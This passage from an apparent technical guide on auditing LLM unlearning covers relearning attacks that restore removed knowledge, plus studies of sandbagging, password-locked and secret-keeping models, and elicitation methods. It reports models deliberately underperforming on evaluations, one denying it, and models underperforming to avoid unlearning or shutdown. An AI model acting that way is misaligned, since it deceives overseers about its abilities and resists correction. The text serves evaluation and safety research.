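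The 78% estimate is also imprecise. With 100 held-out facts, and if we treat the three scores as independent, its 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 100%.

### From relearning speed to held-out facts

Early relearning tests counted the training steps a model needed to regain its score on the forgotten material. Deeb and Roger (2024) object in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this count has no baseline. If a model recovers in 50 steps, the count alone doesn't show whether it had retained the facts or learned them again.

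The retraining text could also contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point to a test that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked about Harry's friends, whom those books name. They kept the answers out of their own retraining text. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to unlearn ten TOFU authors from a small model, Phi-1.5, then retrained it on text that never mentioned certain books. Asked to continue a list of works by the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the original model gave "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only one of his other books, the model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded when unlearning had been light, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

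A second experiment gave the model even less chance to guess. Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, removed it by gradient ascent, and retrained the model on general facts about three characters. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the true text from 0.84 to 0.19, and retraining raised it to 0.78. When they removed the excerpt by negative preference optimization instead, retraining raised the overlap from 0.03 to 0.72. General facts about the characters don't contain the novel's sentences, so the wording must have come from the weights. The test covered only 15 passages, but the effect is too large to be an accident of the sample.

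Deeb and Roger turned the idea into a general test with a strict definition of removal. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the correct answer to a question, removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

meaning that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the original model would have learned 1949, but after complete removal nobody could tell from the weights which year it had learned. A high score on held-out facts rules this out. A low score doesn't establish it, because different training might have worked better.

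The test is valid only if the facts are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger used dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn each set of facts written as ordinary text, retrained it on four-fifths of the facts written as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, representation misdirection or training on wrong answers, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the score that the original model reached after the same training.

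That figure is a plain ratio, with no reference score subtracted. If the original score were 70% and the reference score 30%, a ratio of 88% would correspond to a recovered share of 79%. The correction is modest and doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge remained.

Deeb and Roger ran a control with randomly generated birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned these dates was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, where guessing would give 25%. Random dates offer no clues to one another, so the extra six points probably arose because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and reported the best score on the held-out facts. Anyone who picks the best of many attempts for the unlearned model should do the same for the reference model.

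### What the test can detect

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it the birthdays of invented people while changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays while changing only the second half. The layers that stored the facts therefore did not change, but the score fell to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

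With 31.2% as the reference level, the recovered share is again about 78%, even though unlearning had not changed the layers that held the facts. The recovered share is therefore better treated as a minimum for how much knowledge remains than as an estimate. Deeb and Roger expect the test to do worse if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on one fact might then not help recover another.

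How a model learned the facts also matters. When the invented birth years came from a short round of extra training, models treated with gradient difference or trained on wrong answers regained less than 35% of the original score. That is about what a model with no knowledge of the birth years would score, if the original score was close to 100%. Representation misdirection still left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that extra training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, although they tested only one such dataset. TOFU models also learn about their authors through extra training, so a method that passes a relearning test on TOFU may still fail on Anna Weber's address, which a model would have picked up in its main training.

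### Why a little training restores so much

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the model's internal states. Across the texts in a forget set, these states vary a lot along a few *dominant* directions and very little along thousands of *minor* ones. Many texts share the dominant directions, while the minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text.

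For each direction $v_k$, Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the change made by unlearning disappeared after retraining:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle}.$$

Here $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the states of the original, unlearned and retrained models. If unlearning moves a state from 5 to 1 along some direction and retraining moves it back to 4.6, the recovery is 90%. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Changes along minor directions were much more likely to remain after retraining.

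A simplified model of training gives the approximate rule

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. Training that reverses 90% of the change along the first reverses only about 2% along the second. This would explain why held-out facts return. Training on any of the forgotten facts restores directions that they all share, much like the shared route that Song and colleagues proposed.

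By this rule, changes along minor directions would also disappear eventually, after about 100 times as many steps in the example. Xiao and colleagues argue that these changes would persist, because the signals from different training texts cancel out along those directions. Both arguments rely on a linear approximation of training, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation.

The account also suggests keeping unlearning away from the dominant directions as a remedy. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes these directions from the internal states before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes them from the weight updates. The table shows scores on held-out dates of historical events, on which the original model scored 68.4%. The last two columns apply the recovered-share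 formula with two assumed reference scores, 25% for guessing and 31% for the level Deeb and Roger's control reached on birth years.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share (reference 25%) | Recovered share (reference 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% | 89% |
| With MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 69% | 64% |
| With CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 29% | 17% |
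| With both | 31.7% | 33.7% | 20% | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from CIR. This still fits the account, because CIR also avoids dominant directions. The choice of reference score hardly matters when nearly all the knowledge returns, but it changes the last result by a factor of almost three. A measured reference score is therefore much more important for an auditor who wants to claim that little knowledge returned than for one who has found that most of it did.

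Xiao and colleagues also tested whether removing the dominant directions worked better than removing others. On cybersecurity questions, they combined CIR with another unlearning method and removed 32 directions from the loss. Scores after retraining were 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% for directions in the middle of the ranking and 37.6% for random ones. They emphasize the rise during retraining, which was 5.7 points for the dominant directions and 17.7 for random ones. But the model in the random case started at 19.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so about five points of its rise only brought it back to chance. The 6-point difference in final scores is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 12-point difference in rises.

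### A method that resists retraining

*Unlearning That Lasts* reports the most resistant method among these tests, JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. For both, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

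$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this quantity has an upper limit. It also produces only small updates at the start, when "No idea" is still very improbable. Unlearning can therefore continue longer without wrecking the model.

The test used 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. A question counted as answered if the model answered at least one of many wordings correctly. Llama 3.2 3B answered 76% of the questions before unlearning. The table shows the results of training the unlearned models further on unrelated text or on the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics such as other volcanoes.

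| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| "No idea" with Kullback–Leibler loss | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Representation misdirection | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The unrelated text didn't contain the answers, so the rise from 1% to 48% after gradient difference is good evidence of suppression, even without a reference model. It also shows that a company could accidentally undo its own unlearning during a routine update.

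In a harder test, the JensUn model was trained on the forgotten questions from two topics and then asked about the other three. It answered 5% of those correctly after 200 training steps and 15% after 1,000. Even if a reference model would have scored zero, so that the whole 15% counted as recovered knowledge, that is only about a fifth of the original 76%. In another test, which used only the 20 Salem questions, training on up to ten of them brought back the answer to at most one of the others.

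These results are unusually strong, but they come from the researchers who developed the method, and from one small model and five topics. They also don't show that the facts are gone. JensUn trains a model to give a fixed refusal, and Song and colleagues found in their audit that names were still easy to read from internal states after other kinds of refusal training. Someone would need to run probes or activation patching on a JensUn model to tell whether the facts have disappeared or are only harder to restore.

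### The models that lost most and regained most

Ataee and Triantafillou gave the same short retraining to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been unlearned on WMDP using various methods. The original model scored 69.8% on the biosecurity questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive representation misdirection | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| Representation misdirection | 32.9% | 69.4% |
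| Simplified negative preference optimization | 50.2% | 69.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Direct preference optimization | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Every model in the first five rows returned to almost exactly its original score, so the two that had seemed to forget most regained most. A ranking based on ordinary tests would have put those two first among the models that still worked. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the size of the internal change on target text correlated at 0.65 with the amount regained across 11 models. This is roughly what one would expect if models that had lost more simply had more to regain, so it doesn't make the internal measure useful for predicting how much a single model will regain.

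The training documents came from the forget set, and the comparison had no reference model, so new learning could have contributed to the recovery. Results from the other models suggest that it contributed little. Three methods had barely changed the model, and the same training raised those models' biosecurity scores by at most 0.7 points. Five models learning the subject from scratch would also be unlikely to all stop within about a point of the original score.

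The models produced by gradient ascent and gradient difference both belong to TRIAGE's global-damage class, which may be why they seem to resist retraining. After gradient ascent, accuracy on general questions was 26.8%, and retraining raised it only to 28.7%. Relearning results, like output-test results, therefore need to include a score on unrelated material. If that score is close to chance, low recovery doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed.

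### Training budgets

"The facts did not come back" means little without the amount of training. The tests above used very different amounts.

| Test | Training material | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, TOFU | Text about the same authors without the held-out titles | Up to 64 steps | Over 70% of attempts succeeded after light unlearning |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 questions | Six passes at each of six learning rates | At least 88% of the original model's score |
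| *Unlearning That Lasts* | Forgotten questions on two of five topics | 200 or 1,000 steps | 5% or 15% of held-out questions answered |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | 50 documents | Five passes, about 63 steps | Working models returned to almost the original score |

Too little retraining can make a method look better than it is, as the rise from 5% to 15% for JensUn shows. But recovery can also fall with more training, as it did after about 40 steps in Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, perhaps because the model had begun to fit the retraining text too closely. So an auditor should test the model on the held-out facts at several points during training and report all the results.

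The training settings can matter as much as the number of steps. Some unlearning methods are designed to make further training slow or ineffective. Deeb and Roger tested one such model with a wider range of settings than usual, and after training it reached about the same accuracy as the original model did. Any claim that a model resists relearning should include the settings the auditor tried. It should also include the number of unlearning steps, since 200 extra steps made the difference between 23% and 3% for JensUn.

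The result of a relearning test also depends on the form of the question. After representation misdirection, Hu and colleagues could easily restore answers to multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences, so either test alone would have been misleading.

### Recovery after compressing the weights

Knowledge can also return without any training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often *quantize* it, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values within each group of weights.

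Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. When unlearning makes many such small changes, rounding can undo much of it. *Unlearning That Lasts* cites earlier work in which compression restored knowledge after several existing methods. JensUn models showed no such recovery at eight or four bits.

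Compressing a model by rounding its weights adds no text, so it can't add a fact to the model. If Anna Weber's address appears after rounding, and rounding has no similar effect on a model never trained on it, the address was still in the weights. The test also takes little enough compute to run on every model before release. Passing it is weak evidence that the address is gone, though, because unlearning may only have moved the weights further than the rounding error, which gradient ascent can do by damaging the whole model.

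### Whether any model can learn anything

One objection to relearning tests is that they are too strict. Enough training can teach a language model almost any fact, even one it has never encountered. If an auditor types in Anna Weber's address and the model repeats it, unlearning has not failed, because the auditor already had the address.

Leaving some facts out of the training text answers most of this objection. The model then has to get those answers from its weights, from clues or by guessing, and the reference model shows how well a model can do with only clues and guesses. The concern is that someone who knows a few harmless details about Anna Weber could use them to extract other details about her.

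Relearning speed is useful when there are too few facts to hold any back from the retraining. An auditor could train one copy of the unlearned model on her true former address and 20 other copies on invented addresses of the same form. If the copy trained on the true address needs the fewest steps to learn it, the unlearned model may have kept a trace of it. As with the probe test that mixes her address with invented ones, the auditor would need similar results for several details. This comparison provides the baseline that early tests of relearning speed lacked. It could still mislead if the true street is better known than the invented ones, or if the unlearning method has made the true address especially hard to learn.

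### Testing a private person's details

Most of these experiments had at least 100 facts, while the original model may be known to hold only 25 details about Anna Weber. The auditor can divide them into five groups of five, retrain a fresh copy of the unlearned model on four groups each time, and test it on the fifth, so that each detail is held out once. Details that can be inferred from each other, such as her employer and her work address, belong in the same group. As in the coverage estimate from 25 details, the true rate could still be as high as 11% even if the result is zero.

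The missing reference model is harder to replace. One rough substitute is to train another copy of the unlearned model on the training details under an invented name, then count how often it gives Anna Weber's held-out details for the invented person. If it places that person in Graz because the employer is there, the same clue could explain the answer about Weber. This may set the reference too high, and the recovered share too low, because a distinctive combination of employer and birthday could be enough for the model to retrieve Weber's details.

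Relearning tests may be especially likely to miss rare facts. In an artificial experiment, Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" a varying number of times. They unlearned the lists and retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the full pair in 100% of tests when it had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. The results don't show whether unlearning had removed the weaker link or 17 steps were too few to restore it. An address from a single web page may also stay hidden during a relearning test that brings back better-known details.

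### Facts that nobody listed

Retraining can affect facts outside both the training part and the forget set. If training on Anna Weber's known details makes the model more willing to answer questions about her, the model may also reveal the former address that the original elicitation missed. The closest evidence comes from WMDP, where the forget set contains text on a subject instead of a list of the facts in the test. Ataee and Triantafillou's retraining on 50 documents restored answers across more than 1,200 biosecurity questions. But facts about a private person have much less in common than facts about biosecurity, and none of these experiments measured how often retraining recovers a personal detail missing from the forget set.

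The recovered share can't measure this either, because it counts only answers to questions written in advance. An auditor can also repeat the open elicitation on the retrained model, including the prompts that don't start from Anna Weber's name. Any detail that did not appear in the first elicitation is a candidate for the forget set. Many candidates will be inventions, because the retraining taught the model to give short, confident answers about her. Weber can confirm the ones she recognizes. The auditor can also run the same prompts for an invented person to see how readily the retrained model makes things up.

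If a new detail proves true, the auditor should add it to the forget set and start again from the original model. If no prompt leads to the address, the model may be able to produce it after retraining without anyone noticing, and the recovered share will be the same as if the address had been removed.

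## When a model withholds what it knows

A model may hold Anna Weber's former address, be able to state it, and still not give it when asked. An auditor who gets no address could be looking at any of four situations:

1. Failed recall: the model has stored the address, but the question doesn't bring it out.
2. Trained refusal: the developer trained the model to decline certain requests, such as those for a private person's address.
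3. A locked ability: someone trained the model to answer properly only under a certain condition, for instance when the prompt contains a password.
4. Chosen underperformance: the model's own reasoning about its situation leads it to give a worse answer than it could.

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability in an evaluation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, call it developer-induced when the developer has locked the ability and model-initiated when the model chooses to underperform. They distinguish both from ordinary failure and from refusals for safety reasons.

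### Damage at both ends of the work

When a forget set is built from a model's outputs, refusal and sandbagging leave it with the fewest examples on the topics the model withholds most. For a private person, those topics probably include addresses, health and family, which are also the details she is most likely to want removed.

CONFS, the method from Kim and colleagues, has no protection against a model that withholds what it knows, because it takes every fact from the model's own answers. Even a false address would pass the consistency check if the model gave it every time. CONFS's recall of 0.378 on TOFU doesn't reflect this problem, because the model had been through extra training to answer questions about the authors in that benchmark. Recall could be even lower for a model that withholds.

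After unlearning, a model that withholds a fact looks like one that has forgotten it, as *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out for models that handle both images and text. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that models trained to refuse often don't when the question is reworded. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method may accidentally produce a sandbagging model.

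### Password-locked models

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the abilities a model shows under one elicitation method and those it could show under a stronger one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only a test configuration unless it states how the testers elicited those abilities. Researchers normally don't know the size of the gap, so they build models whose hidden abilities they know in advance.

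In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to elicit the hidden performance without the password. The recovered-share formula from the relearning test also applies here, using the locked model's score as the baseline and its score with the password as the ceiling. If a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, elicitation has recovered 80% of the gap.

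Ordinary prompting showed only the weaker performance, as intended. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test more forceful prompts because they had made no special effort to build models that resist them. Fine-tuning on good answers worked much better. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code. A forget set should therefore contain full descriptions of people instead of one-word answers.

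The locked models recovered less when the training examples were poor. After training on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, they did better than Llama 7B but often still did far worse than they did with the password, however many examples they received. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, a large gap remained even with good examples, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the effect of training on one locked subject usually carried over to the others, even when each had its own password. Training on examples from a subject outside the locking data was not very effective.

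Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to judge the model's attempts but no example answers. It often recovered most of the performance on code, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models could be trained to resist this kind of elicitation. Reinforcement learning also offers little help with unlisted facts about Anna Weber, because nobody could tell which answers to reward.

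These locks may be easier to undo than withholding that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning already trained models. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied facts instead of skills. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

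- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but does not reveal what the instruction says.

A smaller model then had to guess the secret from one exchange. Direct questions mostly produced denials, which contain no clue. Starting the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked far better, with success rates above 90% for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. This method hardly helped with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results. An auditor working on Anna Weber's case should therefore ask in both German and English.

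Reading internal states also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its internal states may not contain the secret at that moment. An auditor who applies a lens or probe to refused questions should therefore also examine the states on questions that require the fact, such as which tram stops near her old flat.

The first version of the experiment overstated how well the internal methods worked. The training data for two of the models consisted almost entirely of material about the secret, which biased their internal states towards it. After the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the methods became less effective on the secret word. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could draw out the secrets.

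### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether one team could tell which of five models prepared by another team were sandbagging. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task unless it received a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges. The other three were benign.

In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models and clearing only Cedar, which was sandbagging. Prompting was the main cause of these errors, since many prompts improved the benign models as much as the sandbagging ones. A probe for deception pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it.

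In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those it got with the password. The team ran out of time before trying this method on Oak's security challenges, and finished with two correct classifications out of five. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points.

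The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the share recovered would be 35/13, or about 2.7. A value above 1 means the training did more than remove the lock. Two benign models also each gained 10 points on one task. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, even though the training reliably removes the effect. This matters less for building a forget set, because the auditor needs the missing facts, not proof of why the model left them out.

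Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests almost eliminated refusals but did not improve the sandbagging models' scores. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but had almost no effect on Oak. If a model withholds information only about Anna Weber, training it to answer fully about other people might not change what it says about her.

### Censored models

All the models described so far were built for research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied released models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to answer or answer falsely when asked about politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently hold at least some of the facts.

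The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. Casademunt and colleagues took the facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them. They asked each censored model every question ten times and counted a fact as found if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts before any intervention and 73% after fine-tuning for honesty. The training conversations were unrelated to the sensitive topics. In the set that worked best, a user asks whether the previous answer was honest and the model replies truthfully.

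The new facts can't have come from the training text, but some may have been guesses. One question was about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests, and "candles" would be a reasonable guess for any memorial. The 73% figure also doesn't measure coverage, because the list of facts came from a different model, and nobody knows how many of them the censored model had learned.

Two prompting methods also gave large improvements in honesty on the Qwen3 models and on three much bigger ones, including DeepSeek-R1. One puts 16 truthfully answered questions before the real one. The other presents the exchange as a document for the model to continue, rather than as a conversation. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked on the secret-keeping models, made the answers less honest here. No method removed all the false statements.

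These results seem to conflict with those for Oak, since unrelated training drew out the facts here but not Oak's hidden ability. This may be because censorship is a general habit in how a model answers, which general honesty training can weaken, while Oak's lock applied to one narrow kind of task. A refusal to discuss private people in general is probably closer to censorship, while a filter on one person's name is closer to Oak's lock.

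### Telling withheld facts from unlearned ones

Dingeto tested whether a readout of internal states can distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has undergone unlearning. The method takes the model's state at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. It calculates the average difference between the states for right and wrong options on questions the model is known to answer correctly. For a new question, it picks the option whose state lies furthest in the direction of that difference. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that worked.

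The table shows how often the readout picked the right answer, and how often it did so on questions the model didn't know.

| Model | Right answer | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B trained to answer wrongly unless triggered | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B password-locked by other researchers | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B after representation misdirection | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after representation misdirection | 0.36 | 0.35 |
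| Qwen2.5 7B after negative preference optimization | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The split is clear on these models, but on Zephyr 7B negative preference optimization lowered the figure only from 0.91 to 0.51. Dingeto describes the low readings as erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back, which is a weaker standard than removal from the weights. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, brief training restored almost all the biosecurity knowledge lost after representation misdirection. A low reading therefore doesn't show that the answer is gone, though a high reading is good evidence that the model still contains an answer it doesn't give. The readout also doesn't distinguish erased facts from facts the model never learned, and it fails on models trained to defeat it.

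A simpler test comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to catch people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that people who don't know the answers to forced-choice questions will score near chance, so anyone who scores well below chance must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing would produce 16 or fewer correct answers only about 2% of the time. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that none of 12 tests of small models instructed to underperform produced such a score. One of the models tended to choose options in particular positions instead of avoiding the right answer. So a score near chance doesn't rule out withholding.

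Asking the model whether it is holding back is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three and Llama 3.1 8B on six. Three other models made no false confessions.

Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four models to answer incorrectly and looked for attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose activity had become less coordinated with that of related heads. Switching off a small share of these heads restored some of the lost accuracy, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But they found the heads by comparing the models' honest and dishonest states, which an auditor can't do without knowing how to get honest answers from a model.

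### How likely this is in practice

None of these studies measured how withholding facts affects a forget set, so the evidence for an effect on unlearning is indirect. The evidence is strongest for refusal and censorship. Developers train released models to avoid certain topics, and the Qwen3 results show that such a model can leave out many facts that it gives after a small amount of further training. A forget set built from the model's ordinary answers would very probably lack those facts too.

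The evidence for locked abilities comes from models that researchers locked on purpose. It shows that such a model could defeat an audit based on prompts, but not that anyone has released one.

Models have deliberately underperformed mainly in artificial situations. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and then denied it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed after a prompt led them to believe that high ability would lead to unlearning or shutdown. Its own experiments suggest that context alone can make models underperform, even if they haven't been trained to deceive. It would therefore be sensible not to state the purpose of the exercise in the prompts used to build a forget set.

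The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on that model's published test results, that large-scale sandbagging would be very hard to hide across so many different tests. This is reasonable for broad abilities such as programming, where a sudden weakness would stand out against earlier models. But nobody has a baseline for how much a model should know about Anna Weber, so one missing address would go unnoticed.

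When a model withholds information about a private person, ordinary refusal is the most likely form, and an auditor should deal with it even if sandbagging seems improbable.

### Fine-tuning a copy to answer fully

The experiments suggest a step to take before building the forget set. The auditor trains a copy of the model to answer fully, then uses the copy as the source of facts:

1. Collect questions about other people, including some whom the original model declines to discuss, and write full answers using facts that the model is known to hold. Having the model draft them keeps the style easy for it to imitate.
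2. Add questions about invented people, with answers that admit to knowing nothing about them.
3. Fine-tune one copy on this material and a second copy on the same amount of ordinary conversation.
4. Run the same elicitation on the original and both copies, with the same prompts and number of runs.
5. Compare the lists, check the new entries and add the credible ones to the forget set.
6. Apply unlearning to the original model, not to the copy.

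The second copy is a control. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions and replies also made censored models more truthful, so some of the improvement may not come from the examples of full answers.

Because the training material doesn't mention Anna Weber, any new detail about her must be something the model learned earlier, an inference or an invention. Her own list of details can help show which is most common. Suppose she has kept 40 details back from the auditor. The original model produces 12 of them, and the copy produces the same 12 plus eight more. If the copy were no better than the original, eight gains and no losses would happen less than 1% of the time. If the control copy gains only one detail, the examples of full answers probably account for most of the difference.

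If the copy produces no new facts, the model may contain no more facts about her, or it may withhold facts about her specifically, as Oak did with its security challenges. The auditor can then train another copy on some of her confirmed details and see whether others appear. This is closer to the training that worked on Oak, but the auditor can no longer count the details in the training examples as facts the model revealed.

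The main danger is that a model trained to answer fully will also make more things up. Suppose the copy produces 55 details that the original didn't, and Anna Weber can judge 30 of them, of which 12 are true. If the other 25 are true at the same rate, the 55 contain about 22 true details and 33 false ones. Adding all 55 to the forget set would include many details the model never learned, which damages what it knows about other people. The auditor should add the 12 she confirms and test the 25 she can't judge on the original model. If the original ranks a new address above 20 invented ones, the address probably didn't originate in the copy's training, although it could still be a false association.

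Training models of this size takes a modest amount of computing. Casademunt and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples per dataset, and most runs needed only one high-end graphics processor. Checking the new entries will probably take more effort than the training. The auditor also needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Without either, the auditor can put 16 fully answered questions before each prompt, which takes fewer resources. Since the copy gives out personal details more freely than the original, the auditor should keep it private and delete it afterward.

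After unlearning, the auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model on the same training material and ask about Anna Weber again. Unlike the material used in the relearning test, this contains none of the facts about her that the model was supposed to lose. If the copy now gives her former address, and similar training doesn't lead a model to give real addresses for invented people, the unlearned model had been withholding the address.

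## Removing knowledge without first listing it

An auditor can keep adding details to Anna Weber's forget set but can never show that the set is complete. Some methods avoid this problem by not building the set from the model's answers. They name only what the model should keep, search the training text, keep unwanted material out of the weights during training, or copy the model's behaviour into fresh weights. Someone still has to decide what counts as unwanted knowledge, but how precisely and when they must decide depends on the method.

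### Naming only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify what a model should keep and have it forget everything else. The text to forget is whatever the model produces when nobody gives it a topic. It first generates 64 tokens of a user's message and then 128 tokens of a reply. Training makes the model's predictions on this text as uninformative as possible, while ordinary training on, for example, medical questions and answers preserves the abilities to keep. With $\lambda$ setting the balance, the method minimizes

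$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

The first term is smallest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Text sampled from this distribution is gibberish, so a separate check replaces it with a fixed refusal. These samples don't need to mention the target, unlike a self-generated forget set about a person.

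The main test used harmful requests wrapped in prompts designed to get around refusals. On Llama 3.2 1B, about half of them succeeded before unlearning and at most 0.3% afterwards. After conventional unlearning with 40,000 examples of harmful content, 21 to 23% still succeeded. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 36.7% to 36.1%.

The results depended on how varied the samples were. When the user's message was only 16 tokens long, 33 to 40% of the disguised requests succeeded. When the temperature was 0.7 instead of 2.0, about 20% succeeded. The method therefore still needs to cover a wide range of possible inputs, although nobody has to write them down.

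Forgetting everything else also weakens a model's general abilities. The same model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 31.3% to 24.9%, the level of guessing, and it could hardly solve any school mathematics problems. It could still answer some questions about biology and health because they resembled the medical training data. If Anna Weber were a doctor, a model kept for medical use might retain facts about her for the same reason.

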